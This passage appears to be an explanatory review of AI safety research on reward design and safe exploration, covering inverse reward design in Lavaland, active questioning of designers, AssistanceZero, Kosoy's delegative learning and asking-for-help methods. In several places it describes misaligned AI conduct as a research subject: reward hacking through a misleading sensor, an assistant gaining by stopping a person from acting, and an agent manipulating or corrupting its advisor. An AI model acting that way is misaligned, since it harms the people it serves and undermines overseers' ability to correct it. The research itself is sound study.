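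The remedy is to compare each trajectory with something that the designer of the planner has chosen deliberately. For each candidate w, the robot subtracts a reference value c(w) before it takes the minimum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- *The initial state.* The features of the starting position become zero, so staying there is worth the same under every candidate. If the candidates disagree strongly about everything else, the robot tries to stay where it is.
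- *The training feature counts.* The reference is φ̃, the behaviour that the proxy produced in training. When in doubt, the robot tries to reproduce the mixture of features that Alice saw and accepted.
- *The other available trajectories.* Here c(w) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(w·φ(ξ)) over all trajectories. Subtracting it turns a trajectory's value into the log probability that a softmax planner with reward w would choose it. The robot then looks for a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

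The training feature counts worked best. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a route like one it already knew. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation. For example, a robot can't match its training behaviour on a map without any dirt.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the whole method in 2017 on simulated grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The robot moved in the four compass directions, and the researchers measured the share of runs in which it entered a lava cell. They compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design and risk-averse planning. The robots using inverse reward design approximated the normalising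 constant with either sampled proxies or imagined demonstrations.

Two of the four conditions gave the robot a ready-made feature for each type of terrain. In the side-effect condition, one feature indicated lava, and the training map did not determine its weight. The reward-hacking condition had two sensors with three features each. Their readings matched on all the terrain in training, but on the test maps, the first sensor gave lava the same reading as grass and the second gave it the same reading as a target. A proxy that relied on the second sensor therefore led the literal robot towards lava. The cautious robot could not tell which sensor Alice's reward depended on, so it preferred targets that both sensors recognised.

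The other two conditions were harder because the robot had no feature for lava. It saw each cell as a list of 50 numbers, drawn from a normal distribution that depended on the hidden terrain type. The simulated designer's intended rewards were +1 for targets, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the *raw observations* condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of targets, dirt and grass, with no lava. In the *classifier features* condition, they trained a classifier, also without lava examples, to sort cells into those same three types and applied the reward weights to its output.

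Inverse reward design avoided lava reliably with ready-made features and about as well with raw observations. With raw observations, the posterior included rewards that implicitly penalised observation values typical of lava, because these rewards were as consistent with the training behaviour as the fitted reward was.

All the methods did worse with classifier features. A classifier whose only classes are target, dirt and grass has to label lava as one of the three, and on a map with several lava cells it has a good chance of labelling at least one as a target. The literal robot then heads for that cell. Inverse reward design has a further problem. The proxy is no longer a linear function of the 50 numbers, so the robot has to find a linear reward that reproduces the training behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward is. Finding that reward is much easier with raw observations.

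These results have other limits besides the small maps and simulated designers. The researchers chose their planning rule and reference point after a comparison that used the same side-effect and reward-hacking features as the first two conditions, so those conditions are not a fully independent test. The experiments also count only lava entries, so a robot that never moves would get a perfect score.

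The second limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede, is that a risk-averse robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold. In the opening example, it gives up a one-in-three chance of 316 points and cannot find out whether it was right to do so. The researchers expected the next step to be using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

### Asking Alice about the flights she turned down

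Once the robot can ask questions, the spread of the posterior matters even if the robot maximises expected reward. Suppose Alice could tell it the weight of the red ground before it set off. It would take the dirt route if the weight was −100 and the shortcut otherwise, for an average of (10 + 16 + 316) / 3 = 114 points. Without the answer it expects 16 points, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is below 98 points.

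Mindermann and colleagues turned reward design into a series of such questions, each of which offers Alice a small set of proxy rewards. In their flight example, Alice's final rule showed that she liked the $7 nonstop flight best but didn't show how she felt about red-eyes. Their method, *active inverse reward design*, offers her two rewards, one that leads the assistant to a $6 red-eye and one that leads it to an $8 daytime flight. Both rewards ignore stops, so neither leads to her favourite flight, and she has to compare two that she had rejected. She would pay $3 to avoid a red-eye, so she picks the reward that leads to the $8 flight. If the two flights are otherwise alike, the assistant learns that avoiding the overnight leg is worth more than $2 to her.

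Several small questions can reveal more than a single large one. If Alice never makes mistakes, her choice of the best of ten proxies has ten possible outcomes and conveys at most 3.3 bits of information. Comparing the proxies two at a time can reveal her complete ranking. There are 3,628,800 possible rankings, so these comparisons can convey up to 21.8 bits.

The method chooses the question with the highest *expected information gain*:

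gain = H(answer) − average over candidate rewards of H(answer | candidate)

H is *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. It is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome. The first term is high when the robot can't predict Alice's answer. The second term, which is subtracted, is the unpredictability that would remain if the robot knew her intended reward. Suppose half the candidates imply that Alice will choose the first option with probability 0.98, and the other half imply 0.02. To the robot, her answer is as unpredictable as a fair coin, but knowing the right candidate would make it almost certain, so the gain is 0.86 bits. If she would be indifferent between the two options under every candidate, her answer is just as hard to predict, but the gain is zero.

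Checking every possible question is too slow, because a pool of 100 proxies yields about 75 million sets of five. Mindermann and colleagues instead build each question one proxy at a time, adding whichever proxy increases the gain most, which takes at most 500 evaluations. They store each proxy's behaviour in advance, so the robot doesn't have to plan while Alice waits. In their experiments, this greedy search did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random questions.

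It can be hard to choose between two whole reward functions that differ in many ways. The researchers therefore designed a second kind of question, the *feature query*. Alice sets one or a few weights herself, as if with sliders, while the method fixes the others at informative values. She can look at the resulting behaviour instead of thinking of a number that would be right everywhere.

The researchers tested both kinds of question on simulated flight shopping, with 100 flights and 20 features, and on a grid where the robot had to approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. The robot usually started with a million candidate rewards and asked 20 questions. They then measured its regret when it planned with the posterior mean in 100 new environments. Even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, although larger questions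 did better at the very start. Actively selecting questions reduced regret further and often recovered the intended reward completely.

The robot could infer interactions between features from linear proxies only if its candidate rewards included such interactions. If it wrongly assumed that the intended reward was linear, it became very confident but still had high regret. A designer who looked only at the robot's uncertainty would have wrongly concluded that the questions had worked.

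In these tests, a program answered for Alice, using the softmax model and the same rationality parameter that the robot assumed, so the results give little evidence of how well people answer. The method also can't be used to ask Alice about lava if the training map has none, because all the proxies on offer would produce lava-free behaviour there, so she would need to see a different map.

### Separate rewards for separate maps

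Suppose Alice does have several maps. Designers usually look for one reward that works on all of them, but fixing the robot's behaviour on one map often breaks it on another. With *independent reward design*, the method from *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, she writes a separate reward for each map, and the robot multiplies their likelihoods.

The separate rewards may contradict each other. On the first map, Alice has the choice from before, between six steps on dirt and four steps that include two cells of grass. She prefers the dirt and writes a reward that penalises grass. On the second map, the dirt route takes ten steps and the grass route is unchanged. That detour is too long for her, so she writes a reward that ignores grass. With −1 for each step, her first choice suggests that the grass weight is below −1, and her second suggests that it is above −3. Suppose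 the robot starts with three equally likely candidates and β = 1:

| Intended grass weight | Probability of her first choice | Probability of her second choice | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.998 | 0.13 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.85 |
| −5 | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

Averaging the two numbers Alice wrote would not give this result, because each number matters only through the route it produces. The example also shows why writing a separate reward for each map is easier for her. A single reward for both maps needs a grass weight between −3 and −1, while a reward for one map only needs a weight on the right side of one threshold.

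Across the two user studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. In further experiments that varied the difficulty and number of grid maps, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret.

In the follow-up experiments, dividing the work helped when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types on a map, the trade-offs were trivial either way, and with all five, designing a reward for one map was as hard as designing one for all the maps together. Designing separately was significantly faster with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although it led to lower regret in all four cases. Maps on which few reward functions produced the desired route were harder to design for, but they led to lower regret because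 they narrowed down the intended reward more.

### Letting the robot choose the next map

Alice still needs a way to choose which maps to look at. Designers typically test a robot, find a case where it misbehaves, revise the reward and repeat, sometimes after the robot is already in use. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot look for such cases during development. After each proxy, the robot updates its posterior, randomly samples possible environments, and estimates how much it would learn about the intended reward if the designer wrote a proxy for each one. It then proposes the most informative environment. The designer can either revise a single reward to work in all the environments so far or write a separate one for the new environment.

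To keep the computation manageable, the robot looks only one question ahead and assumes the designer would answer with exactly the intended reward. Even so, it must solve a planning problem for every combination of sampled reward and proposed environment.

He and Dragan tested this on a simplified driving task where a car must merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. They compared it with picking environments at random and with picking the most crowded ones, where the car is closest to obstacles. With simulated designers, the informative environments led to lower regret than either alternative. Crowded scenes tended to resemble one another, and earlier proxies often already handled their difficulties. In one informative scene, the road was nearly empty, with only two other cars, but the current reward made the robot's car crash.

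He and Dragan also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own university, who wrote rewards over four rounds. Because nobody knew the experts' intended rewards, they counted violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and leaving the road. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations when the robot had chosen environments for how informative they were. Several of the scenes that the experts rated as the worst failures involved no violations, so a search for violations would not have found them. In some of these scenes, the car narrowly missed another vehicle.

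This partly solves the problem of features that are missing from training. The robot can show Alice a map with lava, and if she responds by adding a feature for lava, it can reinterpret all her earlier proxies with that feature included. But it can propose only environments that its simulator can generate, so someone must have thought of lava when building the simulator, even if Alice forgot it when writing the reward. He and Dragan assume a large set of development environments that covers what the robot will meet later, and they warn of unanticipated failures if it doesn't.

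Expected information gain also counts all knowledge of the reward equally, whether or not it would change what the robot does. If the robot is unsure whether lava has a weight of −100 or −1,000, an answer would resolve a large uncertainty but leave its route unchanged. A much smaller uncertainty, such as whether grass has a weight of −1.9 or −2.1, could decide between two routes. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) makes the same point about agents that can ask a language model for advice. An agent needs no advice in an unfamiliar situation if every plausible estimate favours the same action, but asking may be worthwhile in a familiar one if a small change in the estimates would alter the decision. In tests on simple navigation tasks, an agent that asked whenever it was uncertain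 did worse than one that never asked. The paper's own method, which estimates how much an answer would improve the decision, beat never asking on one task but not on another. It also did no better than asking the same number of questions early on, so the experiments support the warning about uncertainty more strongly than the proposed alternative.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers increasingly let a language model write the reward function, and some recent methods treat the result as a hypothesis. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) estimates the uncertainty of each reward component the model proposes. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against treating a generated reward as a single block that the model revises by trial and error. Both are mainly meant to make reward design more efficient rather than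 to find out what the designer forgot.

In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) test several candidate rewards during training. They copy the partly trained agent, train each copy briefly with a different reward, and compare the copies on a separate measure of success. Early in training, the rankings were unreliable because a weak agent had not yet reached the situations in which the rewards differed. In a simulation of a robot arm opening a cabinet, they started with a reward that gave frequent feedback and later switched to one closer to the task. This raised the average peak success rate over eight runs from 0.215 to 0.389, although results varied widely. With rewards written by a language model, the best schedule depended on the set of candidates.

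As in the older work on the reward design problem, a reward can be useful for training without describing what the designer wants. But Wu and colleagues' method needs a trustworthy measure of success to compare the copies. Such a measure is easy to write for a cabinet-door task, but for Alice's robot it would have to include lava, which she did not anticipate.

The same difficulty affects methods that rely on disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) collects several reward ratings for each action, treats them as noisy samples of a proxy, and lowers an action's score if the ratings vary or if several learned estimates of its value differ. It assumes that uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. That is reasonable for careless errors, which differ from one rater to the next. But if all the raters overlook the same thing, their agreement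 makes the agent more confident in the mistake. Inverse reward design avoids this particular problem because its uncertainty comes from what the training environment could have revealed, regardless of how many people looked at it.

### Inferring a goal while helping with it

Explicit questions become impractical when there are very many possible goals. Identifying one reward among a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits, and the answer to a question with five options provides at most 2.3. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also counts bits, and argues that a designer would have to supply a prohibitive number of them to make a fixed objective safe for a sufficiently capable agent in a complex environment, even if the agent learns that objective from data. The result applies to objectives that judge only outcomes and stay fixed while the agent pursues them, so it doesn't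 directly settle what happens if the agent keeps learning as it works.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an agent of that kind for an assistance game in which a person and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 cells and each cell can hold one of ten block types, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with about ten in earlier studies. If all the goals were equally likely, identifying one would take over 1,300 bits, but real houses have floors, walls and roofs, so the assistant can infer a great deal about the goal from a few of the person's moves. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

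A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues separated predicting the goal from deciding what to do. Their neural network estimates which block belongs in each location and what the person will do next. A search algorithm adapted from AlphaZero, the Go and chess program, then uses those predictions to simulate possible moves. The assistant maximises expected reward and uses no worst-case rule. It can start with work that suits almost any house, such as digging the foundation, and leave the decorations until it has seen more.

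The researchers compared it with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. They used a simulated builder to count moves and then asked real participants to rate each assistant out of five:

| Assistant | Simulated builder's moves | Share of house built by assistant | Participants' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation of a human helper | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
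| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks itself. The assistant can learn from such a correction what it might otherwise have had to ask. But the participants had a picture of the finished house, so the experiment doesn't show how the assistant would cope with someone who was still deciding what to build.

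To give the failing algorithm a clearer signal, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct moves, instead of having it share a reward with the person. They note that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could make the moves itself.

The experiment also tested the softmax model of human choice, which most of this field relies on. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one simulated builder to approximate this model and others to imitate recordings of five people. On *cross-entropy*, a measure of prediction error, the softmax builder scored 12.2 and the best imitator 1.9. The softmax builder also worked much faster than people do, while the pure imitators were too slow because their small errors accumulated. The researchers settled on a builder that imitates people but also plans ahead. Minecraft has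 thousands of possible moves at each step, so the softmax model may do better on a choice between two flights. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the model fits people in general.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. Chat messages would be the moves, and a description of the user's task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant completed the task. Because the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant could earn more by asking a clarifying question before answering. How well the training carried over to real users would depend on whether the simulated user answered such questions the way people do.

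## Handing decisions to an advisor and learning from them

The Minecraft assistant could make wrong guesses safely because the person could knock down a misplaced wall, but a robot that drives into lava can't be corrected afterward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example of the problem. An agent can take action a, which gives a reward of 1 every round, or action b, which leads to a state where every action gives 0 forever. In a second possible environment, a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in risks losing all future reward on its first move, and no rule for choosing that move works well in both. The zero-reward state is a *trap*, meaning a state that the agent can't leave and that permanently deprives it of a share of all attainable value.

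Most performance guarantees in reinforcement learning assume either that the environment has no traps or that it resets after each episode. Algorithms designed on those assumptions learn by trying everything, so they eventually enter every trap they meet. That is acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery. People who do dangerous jobs usually know which actions to avoid, even if they couldn't write that knowledge down. Kosoy proposes letting the agent hand decisions to these people and watch what they do.

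### What the agent and the advisor know

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2017) starts with an agent that knows neither the environment nor the reward function. The agent can delegate decisions to an advisor who knows both. When it does, it sees what the advisor chooses and what happens next, but never sees a reward. Because of what the advisor knows, each choice is evidence about what is wanted and what is safe.

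The agent's prior covers a list of hypotheses, possibly an infinite one. Each hypothesis specifies an environment, a reward function and how the advisor would behave. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

U = (sum over rounds n of e^(−n/t) × rₙ) / (sum over rounds n of e^(−n/t))

where rₙ is the reward in round n, between 0 and 1. The number t is the *planning time scale*. A reward t rounds away counts about 37% as much as one now, so t is roughly the number of rounds that matter. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps U between 0 and 1.

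The advisor may make mistakes, but costly mistakes must be rarer than cheap ones. Let V be the most value anyone could still obtain from the present situation, and Q(a) the most anyone could obtain after taking action a. The advisor is *β-rational* if every action a satisfies

P(a) ≤ exp(−β × [V − Q(a)]) × P(the advisor's most likely action)

The term in square brackets is the value lost by taking action a. An advisor who follows the softmax rule meets this condition, and so do others. For any advisor who meets it, the most likely action must be a best one, because the inequality makes every worse action strictly less likely than a best one.

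Kosoy's theorem concerns what happens as t grows. Suppose that the advisor is β-rational under every hypothesis on the list, and that β grows faster than t^(2/3), meaning that β / t^(2/3) increases without limit. Then there is a policy for each t such that, whichever hypothesis k is true,

(best attainable expected U under k) − (the agent's expected U under k) → 0 as t → ∞

An agent with a long enough future gets almost as much reward as it could have if it had known the environment and the reward function from the start. Kosoy also proves that a Bayesian agent achieves this by maximising expected utility, provided that its prior gives every hypothesis on the list some probability. The true hypothesis must be on the list.

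The requirement that β keep growing is modest for everyday mistakes. A mistake that wastes one round loses only about 1/t of the total value, so an advisor who always applies the same softmax rule to the next reward has a β proportional to t, which is more than the theorem needs. The requirement is stricter for traps, because the share of value they destroy doesn't shrink as t grows. The advisor has to avoid them with a reliability that improves exponentially in β.

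### Three actions and six labellings

Kosoy illustrates the theorem with three actions. Action 0 is a trap, after which the reward is 0 forever. Action 1 gives no reward and action 2 gives a reward of 1, and neither changes anything else. The agent doesn't know which action has which effect, so it starts with six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the three effects to the three actions. Without an advisor, and without seeing rewards, it can only guess, and it picks the rewarding action a third of the time.

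For example, suppose β = t^(3/4), which grows faster than t^(2/3), and the time scale t is 10,000 rounds, so β is 1,000. The trap loses nearly all the value, so the advisor's probability of taking it is at most e^(−1000) times that of action 2. Action 1 loses one round's value in 10,000, so its probability can be as high as e^(−0.1), or 0.905, times that of action 2. An advisor at this upper limit takes action 2 in 52.5% of rounds and action 1 in the rest. If the agent always delegated to this advisor, it would get about half of the attainable value.

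The agent can do much better by counting. It delegates for a while, notes which button the advisor presses most often, and presses that button from then on. After 1,600 delegations, action 2 leads action 1 by about 80 presses on average, with a standard deviation of about 40, so the agent identifies the right button with about 98% probability. The table shows the result, and also covers a much longer time scale, at which the agent has time to be more careful.

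| Time scale t | β | Advisor's share of action 2 | Value if the advisor always acts | Delegations | Value if the agent then takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 52.5% | 0.525 | 1,600 | 0.91 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 50.25% | 0.5025 | 640,000 | 0.997 |

As t grows, the advisor's preference for the paying button weakens and the agent needs more observations to detect it, but those observations take up a shrinking fraction of the future. The lead of action 2 over action 1, as a share of rounds, is about β/2t, while random variation after n delegations is about 1/√n. The agent therefore needs roughly (t/β)² delegations, ignoring constants. If β is barely above t^(2/3), this is about t^(2/3) delegations.

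All the delegation happens at the beginning here because only one state is outside the trap. In a larger environment, the agent would delegate again whenever it reached a situation where its remaining hypotheses implied different actions.

### Where the exponent comes from

The same power of t appears in the general proof. Kosoy's agent calculates how much value it expects to lose with each action, given its current beliefs. If some action has an expected loss below a threshold θ, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The total loss has two parts, one that rises as θ increases and one that falls.

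When the agent acts for itself, it loses at most θ per round, and about t rounds matter, so this part of the loss is at most about t × θ.

When the agent delegates, it loses value because the advisor is imperfect. The advisor takes an action that loses L with probability at most e^(−βL), so the expected loss from one delegation is at most a constant divided by β. The number of delegations is limited because the agent learns from each one. If every action has an expected loss above θ under the agent's beliefs, the best action must differ between hypotheses, and so must the predictions about the advisor. Kosoy proves that watching the advisor then reduces the entropy of the agent's beliefs by at least a constant times (βθ)² on average. With N equally likely hypotheses, the entropy starts at ln N and can't fall below zero, so the agent delegates at most about ln N / (βθ)² times.

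Now write the threshold as θ = t^(−a) / β and leave out the constants:

loss from acting ≈ t × θ = t^(1−a) / β

loss from delegating ≈ (1 / (βθ)²) × (1/β) = t^(2a) / β

If a is 1/4, the agent acts too readily and the first loss is t^(3/4)/β. If a is 1/2, it delegates too readily and the second loss is t/β. The larger loss is smallest when 1 − a = 2a, so a = 1/3. Both losses are then t^(2/3)/β, which approaches zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). The agent delegates about t^(2/3) times.

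In the proof, the agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below t^(−1/3). It may occasionally drop the true one, but this adds a loss of at most (N − 1)/t^(1/3), which also goes to zero as t grows.

The constants in Kosoy's bound on the average loss are large. For three actions and six hypotheses, the bound is about 357 × t^(2/3)/β + 5/t^(1/3). With β = t^(3/4), it stays above 1, the maximum possible loss, until t exceeds about 10³⁰. The counting agent in the table does far better, so the bound is loose. But the theorem describes a limit and doesn't guarantee good performance over any particular stretch of time. For an infinite list of hypotheses, it gives no rate of convergence.

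### Why a small chance of the trap is tolerable

In the discussion of Kosoy's essay, a reader pointed out that a softmax advisor takes every action with some positive probability, including action 0, so an agent that relies on such an advisor will sometimes end up in the trap. If this happens with a fixed probability p, the agent's expected loss over t rounds is at least proportional to p × t, which is no better than the loss of an agent that learns nothing.

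Kosoy replied that the objection holds for a single fixed policy, while the theorem lets both the agent's policy and the advisor's depend on t. When more future is at stake, the advisor is more careful, so the probability of the trap falls towards zero. At t = 10,000 in the example, even 1,600 delegations carry a total risk of less than 1,600 × e^(−1000). The worst possible outcome is a loss of at most 1 on a scale where all attainable value is 1, so the expected loss also falls towards zero. The bounded scale also keeps the agent from delegating forever out of fear, which could happen if some outcome were infinitely bad.

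The answer is sound, but it relies on the advisor to avoid the trap. Suppose a human advisor falls into the trap by accident once in a million choices, however much is at stake. Over the 640,000 delegations in the table's second row, that person would have about a 47% chance of falling into it. People take more care when the stakes are higher, but nobody has shown that their error rates keep falling exponentially.

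### When the advisor stops being trustworthy

An advisor's choices are useful only if they reflect the advisor's values. Someone might tamper with the channel that carries the choices to the agent or take the advisor's place, or the agent might manipulate the advisor. Kosoy calls these *corruption*, and the theorem allows for them under two conditions.

The theorem applies only if corruption is avoidable, meaning that some policy gets nearly all the attainable value while the probability of corruption goes to zero over a period that grows faster than t. It would not apply if the only way to earn reward were through a corrupted channel.

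The advisor must also try to avoid corruption. Kosoy defines a modified reward that matches the real one until corruption occurs and afterwards equals the value of the worst policy possible from that point. The advisor must be β-rational for this modified reward until corruption occurs. Kosoy assumes nothing about what the advisor does after that.

Suppose the three-button machine has a fourth button that gives a reward of 1 but also lets a stranger take over Alice's keyboard. Under the real reward, pressing it once does no harm if the agent then presses button 2 forever. Under the modified reward, it is as bad as the trap, so Alice must almost never press it. The agent then learns to avoid the button just as it learns to avoid action 0.

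Kosoy first shows that the agent learns to do nearly as well as possible under the modified reward, where corruption is another trap. Since corruption is avoidable, the best attainable value under the modified reward approaches the best under the real one. Any policy also does at least as well under the real reward as under the modified one, because the modification can only lower its value. The agent therefore does nearly as well as possible under the real reward too.

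Kosoy herself describes this requirement as much too strong. By the time corruption occurs, the agent may know enough to detect it and carry on without the advisor, and even an agent with only its prior could usually beat the worst possible policy. A real advisor therefore has no reason to treat every corruption as a total loss of value. Manipulation poses a further difficulty, because Alice can avoid the fourth button only if she knows what it does. If what she reads and whom she trusts change slowly, she may not recognise any single step as the corrupting one, and then her choices can't warn the agent.

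More generally, the conditions imply that the advisor knows the true environment. Kosoy extends the result to advisors who are uncertain about the environment, though they can pass on only what they know. Some such knowledge is necessary because if an action is a trap in one environment and essential in another, and nothing distinguishes the two in advance, no agent can be sure of doing well in both.

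### An advisor who is merely sane

The counting agent depends on the advisor's preferring the best action, however slightly. An advisor who pressed button 1 out of habit 95% of the time would mislead it completely. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, Kosoy drops this requirement. She calls an advisor *ε-sane* if two things hold in every state:

- the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value;
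- the advisor takes an action that is optimal for long-term planning with a probability greater than ε.

The habitual button-presser is sane for any ε below 0.05. So is someone who chooses at random among safe actions, if ε is small enough. Such an advisor may earn very little reward, but the agent can still learn to earn nearly the maximum because it can now see the rewards. After the advisor presses button 2 once, the agent knows that the button is safe and gives a reward.

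Kosoy's algorithm for finite environments works in intervals. At the start of each one, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. It takes each planned action only if the advisor would have a positive probability of taking it under every hypothesis the agent has not yet discarded. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. After each round, the agent updates its beliefs and discards hypotheses that have become too improbable.

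The check works because a sane advisor takes only safe actions. As long as the agent is still considering the true hypothesis, any action that passes the check is one the real advisor might take, and therefore can't lead to a trap, so the agent doesn't have to estimate the danger directly.

If t = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the agent's shortfall from the best policy is at most a constant times t^(−1/4), on a scale where the maximum possible value is 1. The number of delegations grows like t^(1/4). At t = 100 million, t^(1/4) is 100, while t^(2/3), the rate in the earlier theorem, is about 215,000. The constants again matter, because they increase with the number of hypotheses and actions, and as the advisor's good choices become rarer.

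The agent can use a weaker advisor, but it needs to observe the reward. In the 2019 theorem, the reward function is the same under every hypothesis, so the agent has nothing to learn about what people want. The advisor teaches it how the world works and where the traps are. If the reward came from Alice's flawed proxy, the agent would learn to maximise that proxy while avoiding anything that would be a trap under it.

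The advisor's habits would give some protection even then. If Alice never drives over a neighbour's flower bed, and the agent's hypotheses reflect that, driving over it fails the check. But if the proxy ignores flowers and the shortcut across the bed is the only optimal route, Alice never takes the optimal action. This violates the second condition, so the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee therefore requires an advisor whose conduct already agrees with the stated reward, an assumption that inverse reward design calls into question.

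A 2017 version of the result also allowed for corrupt states, where neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable, but it required that the advisor never take a step that could lead to one. Kosoy noted that even the weaker requirements were unrealistic for people. They also rule out the application she cared about most, using AI to prevent catastrophes, because they assume an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe without help.

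### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's agents keep a probability for every hypothesis, which is practical only when there are few hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) uses a measure of similarity instead. Its advisor, called a mentor, follows a fixed policy that need not be optimal. At each step, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks the mentor what to do.

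The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The goal is therefore much stricter than in ordinary learning problems, where a small average error is good enough. Plaut and colleagues require the *total* gap between the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's to go to zero as the number of steps T grows. They also require the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to go to zero.

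The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It relies instead on an assumption called *local generalisation*: if the mentor's choice for input x′ is used on input x, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's choice for x by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could still hold under a description of the input that places the two spots far apart.

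Assuming local generalisation is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The assumption limits the harm from any one wrong guess, but if the mentor's policy could be anything, the agent keeps guessing wrong and the small risks add up.

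The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. With two actions, it is enough for the class to have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the inputs can force on the best possible learner. Some very simple classes fail this condition, such as the one where the mentor operates whenever a spot is larger than a cutoff that could be any real number. An adversary can keep presenting spots in the interval where the cutoff might still lie, forcing mistakes forever. Plaut and colleagues also cover this case if the inputs are partly random, so that an adversary can't confine them to an arbitrarily narrow interval. The class then only needs a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible pattern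 of answers.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to combine an ordinary learning algorithm with a rule for when to ask a mentor for help. The algorithm predicts the mentor's action. Before the agent acts on a prediction, it looks for the nearest earlier input on which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If that input is more than a distance d from the current one, the agent asks for help again. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.

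If the prediction is right, the agent does what the mentor would have done and loses nothing. If it is wrong, the mentor still chose that action on an input within distance d, so the loss is at most L × d. With M wrong predictions, the total loss is at most L × d × M. A smaller d reduces this loss but makes more inputs count as unfamiliar. The number of requests needed to cover a space with n dimensions grows like 1/dⁿ. Shrinking d at the right rate as T increases makes both the total loss and the rate of asking go to zero.

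### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent may avoid catastrophe by doing nothing at all, but the same construction also leads to good rewards in environments where actions have permanent consequences. The researchers compare two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent. In their "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the difference in reward counts against the agent at every later step. Some earlier definitions would have judged the agent only on how well it behaved once it was in Hell.

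The safety guarantee leads to a reward guarantee because the agent never sees its payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so the safety guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Some of those functions measure the chance of moving into the kinds of states that the mentor would reach. An agent that does well by all of them must end up in states about as good as the mentor's and act about as well there. The researchers prove that the average shortfall in reward per step goes to zero. Avoiding disaster in one particular environment is not, in general, enough to do well in it, and they don't claim that it is.

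The cost rises steeply with the number of dimensions n. Both the total shortfall and the number of requests grow roughly like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constants, the requests over a million steps come to:

| Dimensions | Exponent | Requests | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.955 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.995 | 934,000 | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the agent would need about 10⁴⁴ steps before this rate fell to 1%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is barely slower than T, and suggest that recorded examples could spare the agent from having to ask questions across the whole space. They also point out that the agent must measure distances perfectly. That amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. The agent must also observe the whole state and know which class the mentor's policy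 belongs to.

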